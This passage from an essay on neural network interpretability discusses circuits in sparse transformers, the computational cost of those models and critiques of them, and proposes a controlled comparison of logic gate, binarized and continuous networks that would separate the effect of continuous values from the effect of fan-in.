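From this description, the team predicted two errors and confirmed both in the model. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment raises the average, so the model closes a simple list with two brackets. A very long nested list lowers the average, so the model closes it with only one. The team therefore understood a mechanism that depends on a continuous quantity well enough to predict these failures.

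The list circuit was also much less tidy. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the simplified description leaves out another 59 components with 1,217 more connections. The circuit would probably be difficult to trace without knowing the task. The team chose tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted. Some neurons still served several purposes. The team also lists continuous features as a limitation, because a full explanation must cover how strongly the feature activates as well as when.

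These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. The team also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Critics argue that, in general, a mild push towards sparsity leaves a network almost as messy as before, while a push strong enough to help makes it too weak or too computationally demanding to be useful.

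Gao and colleagues largely accept this for the most capable models, which they don't expect to train this way. But they think the gap can shrink, because their training left many neurons unused and their software wasn't built for sparse weights. Wider models with the same number of non-zero weights were also more capable and easier to read. They would like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and study those, hoping that larger models contain similar circuits.

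They also linked a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's quote signal from double to single and mapped that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quote. The same method worked less well on a second task. The work on the tweet circuits lacked this kind of internal check.

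### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changes only the values that the wires carry. The gate and ReLU networks of Li, Kratsios and colleagues differ in several other ways, and the sparse and ordinary transformers are both continuous. A proper test would use the same task and match the networks for accuracy, in four combinations:

| | Two values | Continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs per unit | Logic gate network | ReLU units with the same wiring |
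| Many inputs per unit | Binarized network | Ordinary network |

Within a row, any difference in readability would come from continuous values. Within a column, it would come from fan-in.

A logic gate network before hardening is a poor continuous twin for the hardened network, even though the two have the same wiring and often nearly the same accuracy. Training has already pushed most of its units close to a single gate, which would make it readable even though its values are continuous. Two-input ReLU units would make a better twin because they could take intermediate values.

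The tasks should have known answers, such as small adders or the rule for the Game of Life, and the experimenters could widen the weaker networks until all four were equally accurate. They could then count the explanations that fit each network, as Méloux and colleagues did. They could also ask people who don't know the task to examine each network, name its function, and predict the effect of forcing a wire to a new value.

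The XOR sub-network with 24 gate assignments already provides a small piece of evidence for the top row. None of its neurons reads more than two others, so high fan-in can't explain the ambiguity, and a circuit of five gates in the same arrangement would have a single reading. This suggests that continuous values add some difficulty of their own. For larger networks, the evidence points more towards fan-in, because sparse connections made circuits sixteen times smaller while values stayed continuous, and neurons that output only bits can still compute in superposition.
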